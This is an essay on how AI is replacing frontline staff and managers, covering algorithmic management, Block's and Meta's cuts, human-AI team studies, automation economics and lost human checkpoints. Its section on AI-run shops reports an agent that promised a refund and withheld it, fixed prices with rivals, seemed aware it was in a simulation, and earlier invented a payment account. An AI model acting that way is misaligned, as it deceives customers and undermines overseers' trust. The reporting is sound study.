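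Leggett suggests small teams in which beginners work as apprentices beside experienced staff, a manager and an AI specialist. These apprenticeships are hard to fund. Beginners used to earn their wages by answering easy requests while they learned. If AI answers those requests for a few cents, the company is paying mainly for training, and an apprentice may leave before the company gets any return. It could keep some easy cases for apprentices, but that would cost more than letting the AI handle them.

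The AI may also depend on these workers. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from skilled workers' chats, and the researchers warned that later versions might handle new problems less well if those workers contributed fewer answers of their own. A company without first-line staff could train its AI on specialists' answers instead, but those answers would be far fewer and would cover only the cases the AI had passed on.

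## How far has replacement gone in management?

At the online shop, the first-line worker loses the job before the supervisor. Ride-hailing companies automated supervision first. Uber, for example, had software take over most of the dispatching and supervising of drivers years ago, while people kept driving the cars.

Software has taken over some parts of a manager's job much more than others. The regional manager in the price-rise example passes information up and down, allocates work, evaluates staff, sets goals for the region and is responsible for the results. On driving and delivery platforms, software already allocates the work and does much of the evaluation. Block is trying to have AI pass information up and down. People still set the goals of almost every company, and company law leaves the final responsibility with them.

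### The manager went first

Platforms such as Uber and Amazon Flex manage workers with software, which researchers call algorithmic management. Uber's app offers drivers trips and maps the routes. Amazon Flex pays people to deliver parcels in their own cars. Its app plans each driver's round and tracks how closely the driver keeps to it, and a driver who gets too many warnings loses the work. In Amazon's warehouses, similar systems direct staff to the next item and time them as they fetch it.

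The sociologist Diana Enriquez interviewed workers about what happens when the software is wrong. *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (Enriquez 2023) describes a driver whose app chooses a street the driver knows is hazardous. The driver may get a bad rating for taking a longer route to avoid it, but following the app may damage the car, and the repair may cost more than the trip earned. If a parcel's destination lies off the planned route, the driver can leave the route and risk a warning, or circle the house burning petrol in the hope that the app will recalculate.

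A human dispatcher could take a phone call and change the route. These platforms often have nobody to call, so drivers correct the software's mistakes themselves and bear the consequences. Enriquez found that workers who lost such jobs mostly lost them for failing to obey "optimized" instructions. The company may never learn that an instruction was bad, because its records show a completed delivery and a driver who left the route. This makes the software look more capable than it is, which would matter a good deal if the company later replaced the drivers too.

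In *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, Stark and Vanden Broeck object to defining algorithmic management as the delegation of managers' tasks to algorithms, because nobody previously did some of the tasks that algorithms now perform. Taxi companies didn't send a supervisor on every ride, for example, but Uber can have every ride rated by the passenger, whom it doesn't employ. Counting the managers who lost their jobs would therefore miss part of the change.

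Enriquez wrote in 2023 that automated management was mostly confined to low-paid work and would not stay there. A lawsuit suggests that it may have reached office staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that 26 employees sued the company in July. They allege that it used AI systems and activity-monitoring data in choosing whom to dismiss, and that the cuts fell disproportionately on people on medical, parental or family leave. These are only allegations, but such a mistake could easily happen, since a person on leave produces no activity to monitor.

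### Block without messengers

Block's staff mostly work remotely, so their decisions, plans and code leave a written record. Dorsey's plan to replace managers' reports with AI depends on that record. Dorsey and Botha write that earlier experiments with flat structures at Spotify, Zappos and Valve failed to solve the problem because no technology could pass on information as well as a hierarchy does.

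Their plan gives the other parts of management to people in three roles. Specialists build and run the systems, and make decisions in their own area without waiting for instructions. A "directly responsible individual" owns one problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days and can draw on staff from several teams. "Player-coaches" do technical work themselves and help colleagues develop. People still do much of a manager's work under other job titles, while software takes over the reports and status meetings.

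On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In a note to staff, quoted in Thubron's *Jack Dorsey says AI is driving Block's massive layoffs* (2026), he wrote that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". Block's share price rose more than 24% in after-hours trading. Dorsey said he preferred one large cut because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale", according to The Indian Express' *Block cuts 4,000 jobs amid shift to AI tools*. He also accepted that the company might have chosen some of the wrong roles to cut.

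AI was probably not the only reason for Block's job cuts. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* reports that the workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 three years later. Dorsey admitted to over-hiring and to building separate organisations for the company's two main products, Square and Cash App. Even after the cut, Block had about 50% more people than before the pandemic.

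Block had already begun removing managers in 2025, for a different stated reason. In a round of 931 layoffs that year, it dismissed 80 managers and moved another 193 into jobs without staff to manage, according to Engadget's *Block reportedly lays off almost 1,000 employees*. Dorsey said then that a flatter company would move faster, and denied that he was replacing people with AI.

### How flat can a company get?

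Dorsey now wants only two or three levels between himself and any employee, according to Xataka's *Jack Dorsey acaba de explicar por qué despidió a 4.000 personas*, an account of his interview with *Harvard Business Review*. Simple arithmetic shows how much that demands. If every leader has *s* direct reports and there are *n* levels between the chief executive and the staff at the bottom, the number of people below the chief executive is:

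**s + s² + … + sⁿ⁺¹**

The table gives the value of *s* that a company needs at Block's old and new sizes.

| Levels in between | Reports per leader, 10,000 people | Reports per leader, 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 17.8 |

With three levels, each leader at the smaller Block would have eight or nine direct reports. That is barely above the limit of eight that Dorsey and Botha say organisations have faced since the Roman army, so Block could nearly reach three levels without any new technology. Two levels would be a real test of the idea, because each leader would have about 18 direct reports.

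### What happened at Block afterwards

Block has grown since the cut. Its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.2 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Four quarters at that level would give a company of 6,000 people about $2.1 million in gross profit per employee, which meets Dorsey's target of more than $2 million.

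But on the day of the announcement, Block was already forecasting 22% growth for the quarter then under way. Losing 40% of its staff doesn't seem to have slowed or sped up its growth. Adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits almost all of the rise to Cash App's lending business. Cash App and Block's other consumer lending services made $19 billion of loans in the quarter, 40% more than a year earlier.

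The savings on staff are hard to find in these figures. Gross profit rose by about $580 million but adjusted operating income by only about $440 million, so the costs between the two rose by about $140 million. Rising loan losses probably account for some of this. Spending on product development fell by only 11%. The restructuring cost $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left.

In early November Block reportedly made a second round of layoffs, although Dorsey had said that one large cut would avoid further rounds. Less than a week later he launched Builderlab, a product that lets other companies organise work between people and AI agents as Block does, so his account of how well the new structure works now partly serves to promote the product. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, told a conference in October that AI agents would start to appear on company organisation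 charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). She expects employees to train and deploy the agents, which seems similar to managing them.

None of these results show whether information travels through Block as well as it did before. If nobody makes the phone call that reveals that a sales figure is misleading, the company may set a slightly worse price, and the cause will not appear in any quarterly report.

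### Are there fewer managers?

American managers are supervising more people. In Gallup's surveys, the average manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and 50% more than in 2013, according to HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026). That implies an average of about eight in 2013, so about 70% of the increase had happened by 2024, when few companies could rely on AI to coordinate their staff. The rise of 1.2 the next year was much faster than before and may be partly due to AI. Fortune (2026) calls AI "both the cause and justification" of the change, but the averages are not enough to separate the two.

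The average also overstates the change for a typical manager. Two-thirds of managers still oversee fewer than ten people, and the recent increase comes mainly from teams of 25 or more (Allwork.Space, *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps*, 2026). If 3% of managers went from six direct reports to 40, the average would rise by one with no change for anyone else.

Reported cuts to management layers look more like ordinary cost-cutting than automation. If software had taken over the work of the managers who left, those who remained would have no more to do than before. But in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, which Fortune reports, 41% of employees said their organisation had trimmed management layers, and senior executives were taking on the operational tasks of the managers who had gone. *Šéfů ubývá, AI přibývá. Firmy ruší střední management, sází na umělou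 inteligenci*, a Czech article from iDNES.cz that draws on Bloomberg, describes the same pattern and gives the example of Citigroup, which went from 13 layers of management to eight.

There is some evidence the other way. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites a study in which employees asked AI questions they would once have asked their manager, which freed some of the manager's time. The article also reports a finding by the payroll company Gusto that workers were more productive in industries with more managers. This doesn't prove that managers make workers more productive, since productive industries may be able to afford more managers.

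Some Russian figures allow a more useful comparison, between managers and other employees. Inc. Russia reports a survey of 119 companies in which the number of middle managers fell by 4% in a year, compared with 1.4% the year before. In the financial sector, the number of managers fell by 2.8% and total staff by 2.3%. Separate figures from a recruitment site show that vacancies for managers fell by 12%, while vacancies in general fell by 19%. The number of middle managers was falling faster than before, but there is little sign in these comparisons that employers had singled managers out.

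Meta has twice tried to cut back its layers of management. In 2023, before AI agents could do much office work, it asked many managers to take non-managing jobs or leave. In May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, including a disproportionate number of managers. In September it began asking some staff in its Applied AI division whether they would like to manage people again, according to Tronco. The offer was voluntary and the reports don't give numbers, so this is a small retreat. Still, the division trains AI models and puts them into Meta's products, so one would expect AI to replace managers most easily there.

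### Software in charge of a shop

Uber's software and Block's tools both serve goals that people have specified in some detail. In a few experiments, people have told an AI agent only to make money and let it decide how.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes one such test, run with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, gave discounts to anyone who argued, and for a while told customers to pay into an account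 it had made up.

In the second round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in three cities with better tools for tracking stock and costs, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. A procedure that made the shopkeeper check an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price helped more. The chief executive may have failed because it ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please, whereas a human boss would at least have had different weaknesses.

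When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation and used forged board documents to overrule its chief executive. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. The test may have been harder than ordinary management because so many people were tricking the agent for fun, but ordinary managers also deal with people who lie for their own advantage.

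By February 2026, the problem in Andon Labs' tests had become cheating. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. It did this partly by cheating. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to send it, and in a version with competing machines it agreed with its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and some of its notes suggested that it knew it was in a simulation.

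Models have improved a great deal since then, so the early blunders are weak evidence of what an agent could do now. The unpaid refund is more worrying when deciding who should set goals, because an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have thought the agent that kept the customer's money was the better manager.

### Why the top may resist longest

A company can't make software legally responsible for its decisions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be human, and Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that the same rule applies across the United States. Directors also have duties, and courts may expect the board of a large corporation to have a system for checking that the company obeys the law. But these rules protect very few jobs. Delaware allows a board of one, so a company could in principle keep a single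 human director and automate the rest of the business.

Executives are also safer than their staff because they decide what to automate. Dorsey made the case for Block's cut in a detailed note to the board, and the directors were receptive, according to Fortune (2026). One of Block's directors, Roelof Botha, co-wrote Dorsey's essay about replacing hierarchy (Sequoia, *Jack Dorsey*). At Meta, the leadership decided to shrink teams by 60% and then Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. A middle manager has no power to call off the cuts. Dorsey also says that a person must always check whether what Block builds fits its values and strategy, which describes part of a chief executive's job.

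A better argument for keeping people at the top is that nobody can write instructions for events they can't foresee. Fagan, a law professor, gives the example of a manager who buys raw materials. The owners could order the manager to buy at a fixed price, but the company would gain nothing if the market price fell. They could order the manager to buy at the lowest price, but the cheapest supplier may sell poor materials or be in trouble with regulators. Owners therefore leave such decisions to managers, and Fagan accepts that no corporation today does without managers' discretion.

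Fagan doesn't think this protects managers for good. Once a decision depends only on things a machine can compute, the owners no longer need a manager to make it. They can separate the predictable parts of a business from the rest, put each into its own legal entity and have software run it under detailed written rules. People might still oversee these entities from a distance, but Fagan sees nothing to stop owners from giving that job to machines as well. International Holding Company, an investment group in the United Arab Emirates, has already experimented with an AI that observes its board.

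Fagan also does not expect directors' duties to prevent companies from replacing people. Suppose a company sells tax advice from software that reads new tax rules and updates itself. Today its directors might need human specialists to check the updates. But the law lets directors rely on subordinates in good faith, and Fagan argues that it should let them rely on software in the same way. If the software became better than the specialists, the directors would only have to make sure that it stayed better, much as an accountant isn't expected to check a calculator by hand. Since companies have every incentive to keep improving such systems, Fagan concludes that the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

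This seems right about many routine decisions. It also weakens the argument from unforeseeable events, because human boards don't foresee them either, and what matters is who responds better when they happen. Even the rule that directors must be human may not hold everywhere. Fagan suggests a way around it using another kind of American company, the LLC. The founders could bind the LLC to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, though the law might not let it continue without them.

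The comparison with a calculator is less convincing. Anyone can check a sum, so people found out quickly that calculators were reliable. If software misreads a tax rule, people may not discover the mistake until the authorities audit a customer years later. Fagan suggests that directors might meet their duty just by making sure the software is up to date, but that wouldn't tell them whether it was still better than a specialist. To find out, they would need someone who could do the work independently and compare the answers, and by then the company may have let its last tax specialist go.

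## Do mixed human-machine teams last?

If Fagan is right that machines will eventually take over even the oversight of companies, the mixed human-machine workplace is a stage on the way to full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue instead that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Both sides have models and some evidence. Chess is the best-known example used to argue that mixed teams are temporary.

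### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a new kind of match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, before each move. People later called such a pairing a centaur. From 2005 a series of online "freestyle" tournaments admitted any mix of people and engines, and amateurs who were very good at using chess software won the first one.

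Nobody can say exactly when humans stopped adding anything to chess engines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares games by centaurs (human-engine teams) with games between unaided engines, but the eight freestyle tournaments it covers all took place between 2005 and 2008. Later evidence is thin because sponsors lost interest. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a centaur chess forum, counts only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much advantage in having a person on the team. In the last of the three tournaments, in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. Kasparov still believed that year that a good operator with an engine could beat the best engine alone. One tournament can't prove him wrong, but the human advantage had probably gone by then.

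So people were still useful in chess at least eight years after a machine had beaten the best human player. A firm whose AI outperforms its staff may likewise do better with both for a while. Some cooperation has also continued since the tournaments ended. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, correspondence players still research openings with their engines. But chess suits machines unusually well because, unlike many refund disputes, it has fixed rules and every game has a clear result.

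### Experiments with human-AI teams

Two meta-analyses pool experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

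| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people did better with AI's help, but on average the stronger partner working alone did better than the team. Teams beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If the same pattern holds over time, a team that now benefits from its human member will do worse than the AI alone once the AI becomes the stronger partner.

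Two tasks from a single study show how this happens. The same AI accuracy, 73%, produced opposite results.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is a calculation of how often at least one of the two would be right if their mistakes were unrelated. On the hotel reviews, even a weak human judge could have added a lot to the AI in principle, but people didn't know when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

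In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided some of the labour, although the experiments may have differed in other ways too. In a call centre, a worker who approves drafts has a role like the person's in the usual experiment, while a specialist who phones the courier has a separate part of the task.

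The 2026 comparison with the better partner rests on only 171 results, since most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments measured task performance, so they don't show whether a person who adds nothing on an ordinary day would prevent a rare disaster.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the division of labour more directly, in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI. This may explain why showing people the predictions added little once the AI was handling the cases where it was confident.

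This is evidence against having a person and an AI work on the same case, but human judgement was still valuable where the AI was unsure. How long it stays valuable depends on how many uncertain cases remain. If the AI is confident about 90% of the shop's 400 weekly requests, people decide the other 40. At 99%, they decide four. Even at half an hour each, that is two hours' work a week, a small part of someone's job.

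Keeping a person in the process as a cautious compromise may also hurt a firm. In simulations in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025), a mix of people and machines did best on complex tasks if the two improved each other's work. Otherwise, the mix could do worse than either alone, because the firm paid for both.

### The cost of the last few errors

Li and colleagues base their argument for lasting partial automation on the cost of accuracy. An AI model improves predictably with more data and computing power, but each further improvement costs more than the one before. At some point, paying people to handle the remaining cases costs less than improving the model.

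Suppose the online shop receives 20,800 refund requests a year, which cost $3 each to answer by hand. An AI that handles 80% of them costs $1,000 a year, and its cost quadruples each time the number of requests left for people halves.

| Share AI handles | Total cost if one shop pays for the AI | Total cost per shop if 100 shops share it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $13,480 | $12,490 |
| 90% | $10,240 | $6,280 |
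| 95% | $19,120 | $3,280 |
| 97.5% | $65,560 | $2,200 |
| 98.75% | $256,780 | $3,340 |

By itself, the shop stops at 90% and keeps people for the rest. If 100 shops share the cost, they stop at 97.5%, and the work left for people falls by three quarters. Li and colleagues find the same effect across 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting goods. When each firm pays for its own system, the tasks worth automating account for about 11% of the wages paid for this work. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy.

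The conclusion that partial automation lasts seems safest for unusual work that few firms need. By contrast, thousands of shops handle refunds, so an AI company can spread the cost of a general model over all of them. The cost of a given level of accuracy may also fall each year, which would move the point where firms stop automating even if the curve relating cost to accuracy keeps its shape.

### Why partial automation can make people more valuable

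If tasks were independent, a firm could compare the costs of a person and an AI on each one, including the risk of mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) analyzes this case. Full automation is cheapest only if AI costs no more than a person on every task, so a single task where people are cheaper is enough to keep someone employed.

But doing one task badly can ruin the value of the others. Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory*, modelled this in 1993, taking the name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He defined the quality of work on a task, q, as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after someone does it. The qualities multiply:

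**output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ**

If five tasks each have a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 77% of its value. That share drops to 41% if the quality of one task falls to 0.5.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the version in which all the tasks are alike. A worker with h hours and productivity a does n tasks, each with quality a × h/n. If machines of quality θ take over k of them:

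**output = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and each hour on a task adds one unit of quality, with no upper limit in this version. A worker who does all three tasks by hand spends two hours on each, and the output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Tasks automated | Output, machine quality 1 | Output, machine quality 2 | Output, machine quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
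| 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 |

A machine half as good as the worker still raises output if it takes over one of the three tasks, because the worker then has more time for the other two and does them better. A machine of quality 2 is as good at each task as a worker who does all three. If machines of that quality do two of the tasks, the worker spends all six hours on the third and does it with a quality of 6, which brings output to 24. Replacing the worker on that task too would cut output to 8. Only a machine with a quality above 6 would raise output by taking over the last task, so each round of automation makes the remaining person harder to replace.

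This protection depends on whether extra time keeps improving the work. It probably does when a chief executive is thinking about a rival, but once a specialist knows what the courier saw, another hour on the file adds little. If quality can't exceed 1, as in Kremer's definition, and a specialist already achieves 0.95, full concentration adds at most 0.05. A machine that reaches 0.98 may then be good enough to take the last task.

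Making workers more valuable doesn't necessarily create more jobs. Imas points out that employment grows only if customers buy much more when the product gets cheaper. Customers don't return more cracked coffee machines because the shop handles refund requests more cheaply, so a more productive refund desk needs fewer people. But in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that radiology had adopted AI enthusiastically and its workforce was still growing, although he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. He thinks a list of tasks may not capture everything a job involves.

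### Slow change, then a jump

The O-ring model also predicts that firms will sometimes automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine in the example costs as much as 22 units of output. At a machine quality of 3, automating one task leaves 27 − 22 = 5 units, less than the 8 the worker produces by hand. Automating two leaves 54 − 44 = 10. As machines gradually improve, the firm automates nothing until their quality passes about 2.94, then automates two tasks together. The chaining model of Demirer and colleagues predicts similar jumps, but there they come from savings on review.

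The last task can disappear just as suddenly. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. In one firm, the worker has 19 other tasks, so the firm must keep paying the wage. In the other, it is the worker's last task, so the firm saves the whole wage. This gives firms a much stronger reason to automate narrow jobs, such as long-haul driving, than broad ones, such as management consulting. A broad job also becomes more attractive to automate as it shrinks.

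Learning can produce the same pattern. *Workflows and Automation* models workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group gains little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, the regional manager doubted a figure because they handled such figures every month. A company that automates only the handling of figures may lose the manager's ability to spot doubtful ones, so it gains most if it can automate the checking too.

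### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a milder version of this idea to the whole economy. In their model, no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives their formula for the gain if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs:

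**new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

Software is about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is ½, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. The same formula gives a tenfold increase if 90% of all tasks become unlimited and free. The other 10%, still done by people, would prevent a larger increase, which would make their work extremely valuable.

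Autor asks whether anyone would miss workers who decided not to come in. Output suffers without them as long as their tasks are a bottleneck, but once computers can do every task, a worker's contribution is worth only the computing power it saves.

The history of automation offers limited assurance that people will keep any particular task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, so the figure is uncertain. The economy used both people and machines throughout, but most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines.

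### Ninety years at the switchboard

A mixed system can last for decades after a machine can do its central task, as the history of telephone operators shows. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889 that connected calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in 1919 and its last in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) ask why a rich company that made its own equipment took so long.

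| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents the mechanical switch |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its local companies to adopt mechanical switching in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's telephones are on dial |
| 1940 | 60% are on dial |
| 1978 | The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island, California |

Telephone operators lasted partly because early machines were no better than they were, and partly because operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, found numbers for people, and handled emergencies. Callers in large cities also asked the operator for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial to let customers spell the name themselves. It also had to replace telephones and directories, and teach the public to dial.

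Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that many of a firm's other activities depend on. In their model, each activity combines its own task with the integral one, and costs are lower when people do both or machines do both. Suppose an activity costs 85 cents when people do both tasks. Automating a task saves 10 cents, but a mismatch between person and machine adds 15 cents. Automating only the integral task raises the cost to 90 cents, while automating both cuts it to 65. The firm therefore automates everything or nothing, and it waits until the saving covers the investment in every part of the business.

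City size explains much of the delay after 1919. Each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so possible connections grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. Manual switching became unmanageable in big cities but worked well in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7% of cities outside the largest 500.

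Nationwide, the mixed system lasted almost 60 years after the first dial exchange, but most smaller cities switched all at once, after two or three years of preparation. The number of operators then fell by nearly 50%. AT&T's engineers had expected machines to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%, but people still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. Older operators kept their jobs more often than younger ones, and the companies hired more mechanics, engineers and managers.

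AI may spread faster than the dial telephone did. AT&T had to rewire buildings, while an AI agent can often use the software and written instructions a firm already has. But those instructions can leave out useful work, such as when staff at the shop's refund desk notice a badly packed batch. Support centres that cut staff and then had to rehire had overlooked this kind of work, like a telephone company that counted only the calls its operators connected.

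### When work becomes training data

When a person corrects an AI's draft, the correction is also data from which the AI can learn to handle similar cases. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy where all work produces such data. In the model, the data makes machines more productive, so firms use them for more tasks, which produces more data. In their words, labour "trains its own replacement". They cite a report that OpenAI expects AI systems to learn from recordings of professionals' everyday work on their devices.

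Whether machines eventually do everything depends on σ, as before, and on η, which measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. If data from one task is useless for any other:

- **σ ≤ 1/η** leads to full automation in the long run.
- **σ > 1/η** can leave some tasks with people permanently.

The outcome depends on whether tasks with little data catch up with tasks that have a lot. Suppose a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to its data raised to the power η. The machine's output, and so the new data, is then proportional to the data raised to the power ση. If ση is ½, a task with 100 times as much data as another gains only 10 times as much new data, so the task with less data catches up. If ση is 2, it gains 10,000 times as much and the gap widens. In that case, machines keep being assigned to the tasks they already do well, and people keep the rest.

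When tasks are hard to substitute, as in the weak-links argument, people's work is more valuable for now. But the economy also needs more of that work, and doing it produces the data to automate it. In the model, wages eventually stagnate in the fully automated economy and keep growing in the partly automated one.

Data from one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if a chain of such links connects every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η. This condition seems closer to how language models work, since one model learns from refund disputes, contracts and computer code together. It is less plausible for work that leaves no record. If the specialist settles a case by phone and writes only "refund approved", a machine learns very little about what the courier said.

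Full automation may take a very long time. In the model, the share of tasks people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halved between year 10 and year 20, it would take until year 40 to halve again. People keep the remaining tasks, even those machines could do, because the machines are more useful elsewhere. But this result assumes a fixed stock of machines and computers. If the stock can increase, output in the model grows without limit within a finite time, so people's share of tasks could shrink much sooner.

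### Which jobs stay mixed?

| Feature of the job | A mixed team is likely to last | Full automation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who does better alone | The person, or each in cases the firm can recognise | The AI, in nearly all cases |
| Number of tasks | Many that affect one another, some beyond AI | One or two, or nearly all already automated |
| Extra time per case | Keeps improving the result | Adds little |
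| Records of the work | Rare cases and unrecorded conversations | Frequent cases with recorded outcomes |
| Number of firms that need it | Few | Thousands |

The first row has the most experimental evidence. The other rows rest mainly on models, though the AT&T case provides some evidence that scale matters. Close ties to the rest of the business are harder to place in either column because they delay automation and then make it sudden.

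Ordinary refund replies fit the right-hand column almost perfectly. The specialist's job is more mixed, because phone calls leave few records but more time doesn't improve a decision much. The chief executive has many connected tasks and few comparable cases to learn from. The regional manager's position depends on the fact that nobody records the calls that reveal why cancellations doubled, which the company can easily change. If the company starts to transcribe those calls and record what the manager concluded and whether it was right, it will be collecting the data to automate that part of the job.

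## What is lost when a human checkpoint disappears?

When a company automates the regional manager's checks on sales figures, it knows how much salary it saves, but the manager's contribution is harder to find in the accounts.

| What a person at a checkpoint can do | Example | Why the accounts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an error | A first-line worker sees that a draft quotes the wrong refund policy | The mistake never costs anything |
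| Notice what no metric records | The regional manager learns that a rival's promotion caused the cancellations | There is no figure to compare |
| Refuse an improper order | A worker won't tell customers that Finance has their case when it doesn't | The refusal looks like low output |
| Slow the process down | The supervisor holds all refunds on one coffee machine until the warehouse explains the damage | The delay counts as a cost |
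| Answer for the result | The supervisor explains to a customer why the shop refused a claim | It matters only when someone complains |
| Keep the skill to take over | The specialist settles disputes by hand while the software is down | Nobody needs it on an ordinary day |

Refusal is a check on bad orders partly because carrying them out takes many people. If a manager wants 40 frontline workers to tell customers a false story, any of them may object or warn someone outside. If software answers the customers, one person only has to change one instruction. The AI may refuse too, but the manager can reword the instruction or try another model, which is much easier than replacing 40 employees.

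It is fair to hold someone responsible for a result only if they could have changed it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. The paper calls oversight nominal when people have a pause button or an approval prompt but can't see enough to know when to use it.

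### Checks that fail before anyone removes them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong (cited in Bauer 2026, *The Institutional Window*). Some of that gap arises because good suggestions helped them, but readers who are right only a fifth of the time when the machine is wrong are a weak safeguard against its errors.

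A heavy workload can weaken a check even if the reviewers aren't biased. In June 2025 a software company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

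| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
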